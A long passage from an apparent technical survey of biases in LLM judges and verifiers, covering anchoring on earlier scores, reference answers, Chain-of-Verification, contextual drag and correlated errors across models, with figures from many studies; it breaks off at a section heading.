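A model has trouble ignoring a number on request because it has to work out what it would have answered without it. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, show that models are bad at this. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. Some versions stated the person's race and gender and others left them out, which showed what each model would decide without that information.

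The gap between the model's answers with and without knowledge of race and gender is given here in log-odds, where each unit multiplies or divides the odds of a "yes" by about 2.7. For GPT-4.1, the average gap was 3.85 with no special instruction. It grew to 4.64 when the model was told to ignore race and gender, and to 9.24 when it was asked what it would have decided if it hadn't known them. The instructions made the treatment of different groups somewhat more equal, but they also moved the answers further from the blind ones.

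Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, found a similar but much smaller effect in newer models. After learning how a short story turned out, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had to set the outcome aside and estimate how likely it had been. On average, their estimates were slightly lower than when they had not been told the outcome. This looks like overcorrection, although Jhang does not establish the cause.

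Deleting the score avoids the problem, but only if it is done before the judge reads anything, so that the judge has nothing to correct for. Christian and Mazor also tried placing a redacted version after the original in the same conversation and telling the model to consider only the redacted one. GPT-4.1's gap was then 7.25, still far worse than with no instruction at all. Giving the redacted version to a fresh copy of the model worked.

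It is also better to delete the earlier score with ordinary code than to leave the deletion to the judge. When Christian and Mazor gave GPT-4.1 a tool for consulting a fresh copy of itself and told it to ignore race and gender, it used the tool in only 24% of cases, and in a third of those it left in pronouns that revealed the person's gender. Code can remove a line of metadata every time. If the system needs the old score, for instance to see whether a draft has improved, the code can store it outside the prompt and compare the two scores after the judge has answered.

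### Newer models

The judges in Kapetanovic and colleagues' experiment are no longer the strongest models. Three studies from 2026 tested newer models, and their results depend heavily on how the prompt presents the anchor.

Numbers that the prompt states as fact still have a large effect. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, asked models to find the language errors in 123 short passages, and told them that each passage had exactly two more or two fewer errors than it did. The two stated counts differed by four, and the number of errors reported differed by an average of 3.3 for GPT-5.4 and 3.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. An older model, GPT-4o, reached a false total of six in one passage by listing one real error and inventing five. Gemini 3.1 Pro was hardly affected by the number, but it also missed many errors. Yang points out that a model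 told to find exactly six errors may be following instructions, so the effect isn't clearly anchoring. He still advises leaving the number out.

The best models now seem to be little affected by numbers that the prompt describes as irrelevant. Jhang showed models the output of a random-number generator and then asked them factual questions. On an index like the one above, Qwen3-8B scored about 0.95, meaning its answers followed the random number almost completely. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed only small effects. This may be partly because strong models can already answer many of the questions, whereas a judge scoring an essay has no known answer to rely on.

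The order of evidence can also anchor a model, at least when the model has to search for that evidence. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, had ten models answer questions from a small set of documents, using at most three searches or readings. Moving a misleading document to the top of the search results raised the rate of wrong answers by 26 percentage points for Claude Opus 5 and by 45.5 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the prompt supplied all the evidence, its order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten models. The two tasks differed in difficulty, but the contrast is a reason for caution with judges that gather their own evidence.

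None of these three studies gave a judge an earlier score for the text it was assessing. An earlier score is another judge's opinion and might be right, so it falls between Yang's stated fact and Jhang's random number. To find out how a current model responds to an earlier score, an auditor can easily repeat the basic experiment by running the judge on a sample of their own texts with and without the score and comparing the averages.

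## When the judge is given the expected answer

An auditor can also mislead a judge by telling it what score to expect. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that they had done this in their own study, *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, and repeated the scoring to see how much it mattered.

### An expected score for the triangles

The study tested whether models that read images attribute intentions to moving shapes. It used short silent animations of two triangles, which psychologists have long used to test the same thing in people. In some clips, one triangle persuades, mocks or deceives the other. In others, it only chases or follows, and in the rest, both drift at random. Nine models saw each clip as a grid of 16 still frames and described what happened. Three judge models then scored each description on how much intention it attributed to the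 triangles (0 to 5) and how well it fitted the clip (0 to 3).

In a 2002 study, human raters scored people's descriptions on these scales. On the clips about persuading and deceiving, typical adults averaged 4.3 for intention and 1.7 for fit, while autistic adults averaged 2.9 and 0.5. Zhang and colleagues wanted to know which group's average the models were closer to.

Besides the scoring rules, the judges' prompt contained the type of clip, a one-sentence summary of its plot and an expected score. For the clips about persuading and deceiving, the expected intention score was 4 to 5, based on the typical adults' average of 4.3. Zhang and colleagues then measured how far the judges' scores were from that same average.

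Showing the judge the expected score makes the evaluation circular. A judge that always gave that score would make every model look like a typical adult, whatever the model had written. Real judges are less suggestible, but any pull towards the expected score shrinks the difference between the model and a typical adult that the study set out to measure.

After an audit of the prompt exposed the problem, Zhang and colleagues deleted the expected score, changed nothing else, and had the same judges score the same descriptions again.

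| Average of the nine models | With expected score | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Intention score | 2.46 | 2.31 |
| Fit score | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Distance from typical adults | 1.98 | 2.13 |
| Distance from autistic adults | 0.64 | 0.73 |

The distance combines both scores. When the judge is not given the expected score, for example, the distance from typical adults is √((4.3 − 2.31)² + (1.7 − 0.94)²) = 2.13.

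The intention score moved the way anchoring predicts, but only by 0.15 points, and Zhang and colleagues give no margin of error for the change. In a second version of the test, which left the frames unnumbered, it fell from 2.33 to 2.25. The models' average stayed closer to that of autistic adults in both versions, so the conclusion stood. (Zhang and colleagues treat this as a distance between averages and not as a diagnosis of the models.)

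The conclusion that models fall short of typical adults was fairly safe, because the error of giving the judge an expected score of 4 to 5 should have made the models look more typical. If the models had seemed to match typical adults, the expected score would have been an obvious alternative explanation, and the original scores could not have ruled it out.

The judges still saw the type of clip and its plot, as the human raters had. A rater needs the plot to decide whether a description fits the clip, but the intention score depends only on what the description says. A judge who knows that the large triangle is coaxing the small one may read coaxing into a vague description. Zhang and colleagues could have had the judges score intention before showing them the plot, but the scores would then be harder to compare with those of human raters who knew the plot from the start.

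### Questions the judge cannot answer

Sometimes a judge should see the right answer because it doesn't know it. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when a model grades answers to questions that it gets wrong itself.

Financial professionals wrote 160 questions about business and finance, with a full reference answer to each. Each question took about an hour to write and check. One question lists the payments on a two-year telephone lease and asks how the lease affects the company's accounts for 2023. The reference answer shows the arithmetic and arrives at an expense of $7,875. The researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a widely used set of test questions, after correcting its reference answers.

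Six models each answered all 200 questions, producing 1,200 responses. Three annotators marked each response, counting it as wrong if any part was wrong. Krumdick and colleagues excluded the 14% of responses on which the annotators reached no clear verdict.

Five of the six models then judged responses as correct or incorrect, with either no reference, their own answer as the reference, or the human-written reference. The table shows how well three of these judges agreed with the human verdicts, measured by Cohen's kappa. A kappa of 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement.

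| Judge | Judge's own answer to the question | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

On questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, its verdicts without a reference answer were little better than chance. A human reference raised its agreement to 0.81. Krumdick and colleagues report that the small Qwen 2.5 7B with human references can judge the same responses better than GPT-4o without them, so a reference could make up for even a large difference between judges. Hiding the reference to blind these judges would have made the audit much worse.

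*Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) had already found that models given a reference answer could accurately judge answers to questions they had got wrong themselves. The judges in both studies are old models, and newer ones can answer more of the questions. But people will also want newer models to judge harder questions, and the problem is likely to recur with those.

*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) proposes an explanation, which is that a judge without a reference has to solve the question again in order to grade it. Suppose a question has k possible answers and the judge finds the right one with probability c. It accepts a candidate answer if it matches its own. If the judge's errors fall evenly on the k − 1 wrong answers, whatever the candidate chose, then:

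P(accept | candidate is right) = c

P(accept | candidate is wrong) = (1 − c) / (k − 1)

On a question with four options, a judge that is right 70% of the time accepts 70% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. A judge that is right 25% of the time accepts 25% of each, so its verdicts don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

When the answer is free text, k is very large, so the formulas imply that a weak judge rejects many right answers but hardly ever accepts a wrong one. Real judges tend to make the opposite mistake of accepting wrong answers.

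### Too generous without a reference, and sometimes with one

Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested judge models' knowledge of a task in three languages, then varied whether and where the prompt included the reference answer. Without a reference, the judges tended to give credit for wrong answers. Adding one changed up to 85% of the correct-or-incorrect decisions in some settings.

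The 85% is the most extreme result, and a changed decision isn't necessarily a better one. GPT-4.1 also changed its decisions when Kapetanovic and colleagues showed it a wrong label. But Kranti and Vajjala checked a subset of the decisions against human verdicts and found that the changes generally agreed with the humans. They recommend testing a judge on a sample with references before trusting it without them.

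Other papers have also found that judges are generous. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) found that even the latest models at the time recognised correct answers well but incorrect ones poorly. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had 12 judge models rate responses to 5,000 prompts with nothing to compare them with, and the ratings bunched near the top of the scale.

At least two explanations could reconcile this with the idea that judges solve the question again. Models may share mistakes, so a judge's wrong answer may match the candidate's far more often than the formula implies. Or the judge may not solve the question at all and may accept whatever looks competent. Either would make a judge lenient towards wrong answers written by another language model.

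An answer key reduces this leniency but does not always remove it. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) had judges mark 4,530 answers to 755 questions about perovskite solar cells. Without the key, two small open models could not reliably tell right answers from wrong ones. Eight passages from the literature could not replace the key, because some questions require a median or a maximum across many papers.

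Qwen3-8B, one of the two judges, still accepted 17.0% of the wrong answers when it had the answer key, and it rejected 7.3% of the right ones. Because about four in five answers were wrong, it wrongly accepted many more answers than it wrongly rejected. The models under test had a true accuracy of 20.4%, but their accuracy according to the judge was 32.5%.

References can also make judges too strict. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judging 624 answers to open-ended factual questions by the reference produced 66 verdicts that were too strict and only 5 that were too lenient. The strict errors occurred mostly where the reference was incomplete. On questions like these, a match is good evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch may only mean that the reference omits another correct answer.

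### Solving the problem before grading

A human-written reference takes an hour per question, so few auditors can get one for every question. MT-Bench, which Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2023, used a quicker compromise for its maths and reasoning questions. The judge first solves the problem without seeing the answers it will grade, and its solution then goes into the grading prompt as the reference.

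The order matters because a judge that reads a fluent but mistaken solution first may follow its steps to the same wrong answer. Fingerprint examiners now follow a similar order for a similar reason.

But the judge's solution may be wrong. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for these MT-Bench questions. They found that 15 had either a wrong answer or a right answer with invalid reasoning.

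Their experiment with judges' own answers shows the effect of such errors, most clearly when judges had to pick the correct one of two responses. Solving the question first raised GPT-4o's agreement with the human verdicts from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it could answer, but lowered it from 0.30 to 0.16 on questions it could not. None of the other four judges improved on questions they could not answer. When judges marked one response at a time, as in the table above, the results were less regular.

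An auditor usually can't tell beforehand which questions the judge will get wrong. GPT-4o got about a third of the business questions wrong, so its own answers would have been bad references for those questions. Having the judge solve a question first keeps its answer independent of the candidate's, but doesn't give it any knowledge it lacks.

Using a model's solution as the reference can work better if a person checks it first. Krumdick and colleagues tested this with several kinds of reference on the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly. The figures cover all five judges.

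| Reference shown to the judge | Agreement with human verdicts |
|---|---|
| Correct, written by people | 0.69 |
| Correct, written by GPT-4o and checked by people | 0.61 |
| Taken from a different question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Edited by people to make it wrong | 0.21 |

GPT-4o's checked answers did nearly as well as the human-written ones, and the margins of error overlap. Whether the reference is correct seems to matter more than whether a person wrote it.

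The wrong references did far more harm than irrelevant ones. They were written in the style of a correct answer but contained an error that changed the result, and they led judges to reject correct responses. Judges sometimes noticed the error and overruled the reference, but *Judging Against the Reference* found that scores become unreliable when a reference contradicts what the judge learned in training. An auditor who supplies references therefore has to check them, because a judge won't always follow them and can't be relied on to catch their mistakes.

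### One right answer or many

The business questions had unambiguous answers by design. Many tasks do not, and a reference can then be a poor guide.

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) compared 14 fast judge models with larger ones. On JudgeBench, a test of judges in which the reference establishes the correct answer, 11 of the 14 scored between 90.3% and 93.4% with a reference, statistically tied with Claude Opus and GPT-5.6 with reasoning. On RewardBench 2, where many items have no single checkable answer, 11 of the 14 did worse with a reference than with a checklist. On items that test precise instructions, Kev-4B, one of the small models, scored 28% with a reference and 50% with a checklist.

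Many different responses can satisfy an instruction to describe Paris in exactly three sentences. A judge that compares them with one reference answer may mark down a good response for mentioning the river instead of the museums, and miss that another has four sentences. A checklist would have the judge count the sentences.

Kumar and colleagues found that giving a judge a reference can either help or mislead it. On 500 pairs with reference answers, they measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on sound outputs and its accuracy on faulty ones. It was 0.645 when the judge had neither the reference nor the relevant background knowledge, and 0.919 when it had the reference. They point out that part of this gain is mechanical, because a correct answer often just repeats the reference. For summaries, which can be good in many ways, a reference summary led the judge to flag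 more correct sentences as errors, although under one of the two scoring methods the increase could have been chance.

### Scored examples as deliberate anchors

Some designers put numbers in the prompt to influence the judge. In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026), the judge's prompt can include other responses to the same request, along with the scores people gave them, and tells the judge to use them as "calibration anchors". Seeing an example of a 7 is meant to help the judge use the scale more consistently.

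Lail and Markham (2026), of the company Composo AI, tested a version of this idea in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*. They used 1,753 items from RewardBench 2, each with one correct response and three others. The judge, GPT-5.4, scored each response from 1 to 10, and it was right if the correct response alone had the highest score. For the calibrated version, they took a response to a different question, had GPT-5.4 score it once, and put the response and its score into the prompt.

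When the judge scored each response once, it was right on 71.7% of items if given no example, 73.8% if given an example of a poor response, and 72.4% if given an example of a good one. Each figure has a margin of error of around two points. An example from a different category of question also gave 72.4%, so any benefit probably comes from showing the judge how the scale works rather than from teaching it about the topic.

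Even this small gain vanished when Lail and Markham had the judge score every response eight times and averaged the scores. Accuracy was then 81.5% without an example and 81.7% with a poor one. They suggest that an example mainly steadies a judge whose scores vary from one call to the next, and averaging already does that. Adding one sentence on what to look for in that category of question still raised accuracy to 83.6%. Using the sentence and the example together gave 82.6%.

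The experiment is a better test of ranking than of scoring. The judge saw the same example with all four responses to a question, so an example that lowered every score by half a point would not have changed which response won. In a system with a pass mark, like the one Kapetanovic and colleagues studied, that drop could make many drafts fail. GPT-5.4 also scored the examples itself. Those scores might make its scoring more consistent, but they don't show how people would use the scale. Examples with human scores might do better, but Lail and Markham did not test them.

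### Supplying knowledge and supplying the verdict

The expected score for the triangles and the reference answers for the business questions both gave the judge information about the right outcome. An expected score gives the judge the conclusion it should reach, while a reference answer gives information about the question that the judge must still compare with the response.

An expected answer is useful to the judge if it helps distinguish good responses from bad ones. The reference of $7,875 for the telephone lease lets the judge favour a response that arrives at $7,875 over one that arrives at $10,500. The expected intention score of 4 to 5 favours a high score whether the description is full of coaxing and mockery or only mentions two moving shapes. That expected score contains no information about the description, and the judge can score the description without it. Zhang and colleagues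 needed the human average only after the judges had finished, and ordinary code could then calculate the distance.

Some material helps the judge understand the task but can also influence the verdict. A reference summary gives the judge information about the task, but a judge that treats every departure from it as an error is in effect using it as the verdict. A scored example shows how to use the scale and contains nothing about the response under review, but the judge sees its score just before choosing one.

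A figure's role also depends on the question. In the example of the failed runs, the log's 38.0% is a reference if the judge must decide whether the report gives the correct rate, but a ready-made answer if the judge must say what rate the report gives. To decide whether the rate is correct, the judge must first find it in the report, so a judge that sees the reference from the start can still misread the report.

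Krumdick and colleagues examined cases where judges had accepted responses that contradicted a wrong reference, and found that most were simple reasoning errors, such as claiming that the response and the reference agreed when they did not. An auditor can guard against such errors by having the judge write down the response's final answer before it sees the reference. If the task has a single correct answer, a program can then compare that answer with the reference. Kumar and colleagues found this kind of comparison to be the most precise check they measured, on school maths problems with an answer key. Nobody in these studies tested whether writing the answer down first would have stopped Qwen3-8B from accepting 17% of the wrong answers about solar cells.

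## Checking a draft without seeing it

Judges can solve a maths problem before they grade it, and Chain-of-Verification applies the same idea to longer answers, one claim at a time. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues designed it to catch hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that language models produce (*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, 2023). The models they used are long out of date, but researchers still use the method. They compared checkers that could see the draft with checkers that could not.

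### Draft, question, answer, revise

One model does all the work, with a different prompt at each step:

1. The model drafts an answer. ChatGPT's list of politicians born in New York, for example, included Hillary Clinton, who was born in Chicago.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions that would test the claims in it, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
3. It answers those questions.
4. It sees the draft again, together with the questions and answers, and writes a corrected version.

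Dhuliawala and colleagues tried several ways of running step 3. In the "joint" version, the model writes the questions and answers them in a single prompt that also contains the draft. In the "two-step" version, the model answers the questions in a new prompt that contains only the questions. The "factored" version gives each question a prompt of its own, which hides the other questions and answers as well as the draft.

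The method works only if a model answers short questions more accurately than it writes long answers. When Llama 65B, the model in the main experiments, listed people of a given profession born in a given city, only about 17% of the names were right. When it answered a separate question about each name, about 70% of its answers were right, so it could often have ruled out the wrong names it listed.

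| Task and measure | Draft alone | Joint (draft in view) | Two-step (draft hidden) | Factored (draft hidden) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of people, precision | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Harder lists, precision | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Questions with several answers, F1 | 0.39 | 0.46 | not reported | 0.48 |
| Biographies, FactScore | 55.9 | 60.8 | not reported | 63.7 |

Precision is the share of listed items that are right. F1 combines precision with the share of the right answers that the model found. FactScore automatically estimates the percentage of facts in a biography that are true.

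Hiding the draft improved the result on all four tasks, but checking at all made a bigger difference on every task except the harder lists. Each set of lists had fewer than 60 questions, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain. Separating the questions did not consistently improve on the two-step version, which suggests that the harm came from seeing the draft.

Part of the gain in precision came from deleting names. On the easier lists, the two-step version cut the average number of wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68, but the number of right names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38.

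For the biographies, Dhuliawala and colleagues also added a step between steps 3 and 4, in which the model compared each claim in the draft with the matching answer and labelled the claim consistent, inconsistent or partly consistent. This raised FactScore from 63.7 to 71.4, more than hiding the draft had. Blind answers do little good if the model then compares them carelessly with the draft. The model has to see the draft to make the comparison, but by then it has already recorded its answers, as in sequential unmasking.

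### Open questions and yes/no questions

The wording of a question can reveal a hidden draft. To check a date of birth in the draft, the checker can ask "When was Fumio Kishida born?" or "Was Fumio Kishida born on July 27, 1957?" ChatGPT answered the open question correctly, giving July 29, but wrongly said yes to the second question. Like "does the text say 38%?", the yes/no question supplies the answer it is supposed to test.

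Dhuliawala and colleagues compared open and yes/no questions on the harder lists. In the factored version, precision was 0.22 with open questions and 0.19 with yes/no questions. In the joint version, it was 0.15 with both. A leak would produce this pattern, since a checker that can already see the draft gets no new information from a yes/no question. But a gap of 0.03 on 55 questions is weak evidence by itself.

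Open questions can also leak the draft's claims to the checker. "In which year did she win the Nobel Prize?" implies that she won one. And because whoever writes the questions has read the draft, they cover only what it contains and miss any important fact it omits. Fox and colleagues avoid this omission problem by listing the facts of a consultation before reading the medical note.

### What a wrong draft does to a reasoning model

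Llama 65B answered without much reasoning. A model that reasons at length might find the mistake in a wrong draft and start again, and then there would be no need to hide the draft. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 reasoning models and found that most could not do this reliably. "Contextual drag" is their name for the way failed attempts in a prompt lead a model to make similar errors in new attempts.

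Cheng and colleagues used eight sets of problems, covering competition maths, science and general knowledge, code, and a number puzzle. They took drafts from three of the stronger open models and kept only problems that these models sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. Each model under test then solved the problems with no draft, one wrong draft, or two wrong drafts. When there was a draft, they prompted the model to check it step by step, declare it correct or incorrect, and then give a correct solution.

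The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 21 problems from a 2025 maths contest, with 16 attempts at each problem.

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1 | 84.8 |
| Nemotron-32B | 80.4 | 65.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0 | 48.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6 | 20.5 |

The column without a draft shows what a blind checker would achieve. Most of the open models lost roughly 10 to 20 percentage points on the maths problems when they saw a wrong draft, and some lost far more, though on one contest a few models did slightly better with a wrong draft. The commercial models lost little, but Cheng and colleagues tested them only on maths, where Gemini 3 Pro solved nearly everything anyway. Newer models may be better at resisting wrong drafts, but these results can't show whether they do so on questions they find hard.

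Every draft in this comparison was wrong, so the comparison overstates the harm of showing drafts in general. Correct drafts usually helped. In a more realistic test, GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own work, right or wrong, and its accuracy declined from round to round. When it made several independent attempts and took the most common answer, its accuracy rose.

Cheng and colleagues used a number puzzle, the Game of 24, to see what the models were copying. A player combines four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24. Each solution is a tree of operations, so a program can count the changes needed to turn one solution into another. Solutions that the models wrote after a wrong draft were closer to that draft than solutions they wrote without it. The models were reusing part of the draft's structure even when they were supposed to write a new solution.

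Cheng and colleagues then tried several remedies:

- **Labelling the draft as wrong.** The prompt said that the draft was incorrect and warned against copying it. Accuracy still dropped substantially on most of the tasks. A warning had likewise failed to cancel the effect of an earlier score on GPT-4.1.
- **Relying on the model's own verdict.** They looked only at attempts in which the model had correctly declared the draft wrong. The Nemotron models recovered much of their accuracy, and sometimes more than all of it, but GPT-OSS-20B stayed far below its level without a draft.
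- **Cleaning the draft.** The model first revised the draft, or filtered it to keep only the useful steps. On hard science questions, GPT-OSS-20B scored 47.0% with no draft and 26.7% with a wrong one under a comparable prompt. Revising the draft brought it to 33.3% and filtering to 43.7%. Neither method fully restored accuracy across all the models and tasks.
- **Further training.** They trained GPT-OSS-20B to start afresh whenever it found an error. On one contest its accuracy with a wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 40.6%, compared with 51.9% when it had no draft. On another it rose by only two points. The trained model also became worse at using correct drafts.

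An auditor who wants an independent answer can avoid these problems by asking the question in a fresh context that doesn't include the draft, but the checker then gets no help from drafts that are right.

### When the model does not know the answer

Hiding the draft did much less in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked four models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen3-235B) for facts that a database can confirm, such as a drug's molecular formula or a crystal's space group, which describes its symmetry.

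In one condition, the models used Chain-of-Verification without outside tools. They drafted an answer, planned questions, answered them independently and revised the draft. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers among answers with a value the grading program could read.

| Fact requested | No check | Chain-of-Verification |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular formula | 21.7 | 18.8 |
| Crystal space group | 5.8 | 6.0 |

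Polat and colleagues call these results "essentially unchanged". The drop of 2.9 points for formulas may be a small real improvement, but they give no margin of error for it. Ordinary self-critique, in which the model reviews its own answer, changed each figure by at most one point. On a third kind of fact, the energy released or absorbed when a compound forms, the grading program misread some minus signs. With that corrected, Chain-of-Verification had an error rate of 29.5%, compared with 31.3% with no check.

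They explain that a model can't correct a formula it never learned, however many questions it asks itself. The models made no errors on the formulas of well-known compounds, but got 58% wrong for the most recent group, which included new drugs such as sotorasib. In *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review of 116 works, Huang (2026) identifies the same weakness of Chain-of-Verification, which is that the checker shares the drafter's knowledge. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that, without outside data, the method may confirm wrong answers.

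Looking up the facts worked much better. Polat and colleagues had a program extract each formula, compare it with a chemical database, and give the model the correct value if the two differed. The error rate for formulas fell from 22% to 4%. Nearly all of that improvement came from the two open models. Qwen3-235B's error rate fell from 46% to 1%, while GPT-5.5's was only 1% to begin with.

### How many errors get through

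A calculation with invented figures shows why hiding the draft can matter a lot for one checker and very little for another. Suppose a drafter gets 5% of items wrong. A checker answers each item, and the item passes if the two answers match, so a wrong item can pass only if the checker gives the same wrong answer.

Let e be the drafter's error rate. When the draft is wrong, let s be the chance that a blind checker gives the same wrong value by itself. Let a be the chance that a checker who can see the draft simply adopts its answer. Then:

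wrong items passed with the draft hidden = e × s

wrong items passed with the draft in view = e × (a + (1 − a) × s)

An independent checker might also err 5% of the time and give the same wrong value as the drafter in a fifth of those errors, so that s = 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. A checker that shares the drafter's mistakes might repeat 60% of them. Suppose that either checker, if shown the draft, adopts it half the time.

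| Illustrative checker | s | Wrong items passed, draft hidden | Wrong items passed, draft in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the drafter | 0.01 | 0.05% | about 2.5% |
| Shares the drafter's mistakes | 0.60 | 3% | 4% |

Hiding the draft cuts undetected errors about fiftyfold with the independent checker, but only by a quarter with the other. The two formulas differ by e × a × (1 − s), because copying does harm only where the checker would otherwise have disagreed. Hiding the draft prevents copying, but it doesn't remove the errors that the drafter and checker share.

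Checking without seeing the draft also produces more false alarms, which someone has to resolve. The independent checker gets 5% of items wrong even when the draft is right, so about 4.75% of all items would fail the check despite a correct draft. If the checker saw the draft and adopted half of its answers, that figure would be about 2.4%.

Llama 65B often wrote a wrong name in a long list but gave the right birthplace when asked about that person alone. A fresh question could therefore expose the error, which made it more like an independent checker. In the chemistry study, asking again could not produce a formula the model had never learned.

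Yet the model didn't usually repeat the same wrong value in its chemistry errors. When Polat and colleagues sampled eight answers to each question, agreement on the rarer formulas averaged only 0.21, where 1 would mean that all eight were the same. A blind second answer would therefore often have differed from the draft and revealed that something was wrong. The calculation covers unnoticed errors, whereas Polat and colleagues counted wrong final answers. These measures can differ because a model that notices a disagreement may only replace one wrong formula with another.

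In their results for formation energies, adding a detector for disagreement between samples raised the share of errors caught from 19% to about 94%, but the final error rate did not fall. Only 46% of the flagged answers were right after the model tried again. The detector also flagged 94% of Claude Sonnet 5's correct answers. An auditor can use disagreement to choose which claims to look up, as long as the auditor has time to look up many that turn out to be right.

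### A checker from another family

If the drafter and checker make the same mistakes, the obvious remedy is to use a different model as the checker. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested this with 37 open models and nine sets of problems. Models judged their own solutions, solutions by other models in the same family (such as a larger version from the same series) and solutions by models from other families.

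They measured the benefit by what they call verifier gain:

gain = share of accepted solutions that are correct − share of all solutions that are correct

If a model solves 60% of problems and 75% of the solutions that a checker accepts are correct, the gain is 15 percentage points. The gain estimates how much accuracy would improve if the model kept trying until the checker accepted a solution. Lu and colleagues ran that procedure with 144 pairings of solver and checker, and the estimates were good predictors of the real improvements after ten attempts.

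Gains were largest when the checker came from a different model family and smallest when a model checked its own work. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Even when the checker and solver came from different families, the checker accepted more wrong answers the more its own solutions resembled the solver's.

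Besides shared mistakes, another possible reason for the poor results of self-checking is that newer models often check their work while solving a problem, which leaves less for a second check to find. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of Llama 3's and Qwen2.5's.

All of these checkers saw the solution they were judging, so the experiment tests independence, not blinding. Dhuliawala and colleagues tested blinding without independence, using a checker that could be blind to the draft but was always the model that had written it. The calculation suggests that blinding and independence should work best together. Shared errors are another reason, besides conflict of interest, for CrossAudit's rule that drafter and auditor must come from different companies.

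Using a different model family helps less on factual questions. Lu and colleagues found the largest gains in maths and logic, where checking a solution can be easier than finding one. Anyone can confirm that a completed Sudoku grid obeys the rules, but confirming a molecular formula takes the same knowledge as stating it.

Models from different companies also share more errors than chance would produce. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. Two models that were both wrong would agree a third of the time if they guessed at random, but they actually agreed substantially more often. Models from the same developer, with the same architecture or of similar size agreed more often, and two closely related Llama models chose the same wrong option 97% of the time. More accurate models also had more errors in common, so replacing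 a weak checker with a strong one may make the check less independent.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an even stronger overlap. When models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. Models that write their own answers have more ways to be wrong than models that pick from a few options, so they would probably make the same mistake less often.

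An auditor can measure the overlap before choosing a checker. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) has each model answer the same questions five times and pairs every answer from one model with every answer from the other. Among the pairs in which at least one answer is wrong, it counts those in which both models give the same wrong answer. To estimate s, the auditor would do the same count among only the pairs in which the drafter is wrong. The questions need known answers and should be about as obscure as the claims in the real drafts, since a test on well-known compounds would have produced no errors to compare.

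## What a judge misses when the source is hidden

Hiding the source from a judge is riskier than hiding a draft, which might mislead the judge, because the source may hold the only evidence that a text is wrong. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, an October 2026 preprint, Kumar and colleagues measured the harm from hiding the source by changing only what the judge could see.

### An answer that could be right or wrong

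In one example, a system used a set of passages to answer a question about the cost of a house extension. It said there was no way to determine the cost, which was wrong because the passages gave a price range per square foot. A judge that sees only the answer has no reason to object, because the answer reads well.

If the passages had not mentioned cost, the very same answer would have been right. A source-blind judge receives identical input in the two cases and can't tell them apart. Suppose it flags the answer as faulty with probability p. It is right with probability p if the passages give a price, and with probability 1 − p if they don't. Its average accuracy over the two cases is therefore:

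(p + (1 − p)) / 2 = 1/2

The p cancels out, so on such a pair even an excellent judge does no better than a coin toss. Kumar and colleagues make the same point with the data-processing inequality, a theorem from information theory which implies that processing cannot recover a distinction the input does not contain.

Many errors are easier to spot. A false claim may contradict what the judge learned in training, or may just be implausible. A judge can therefore still do better than chance without seeing the source, though only an experiment can show by how much.

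### The same judges with and without the source

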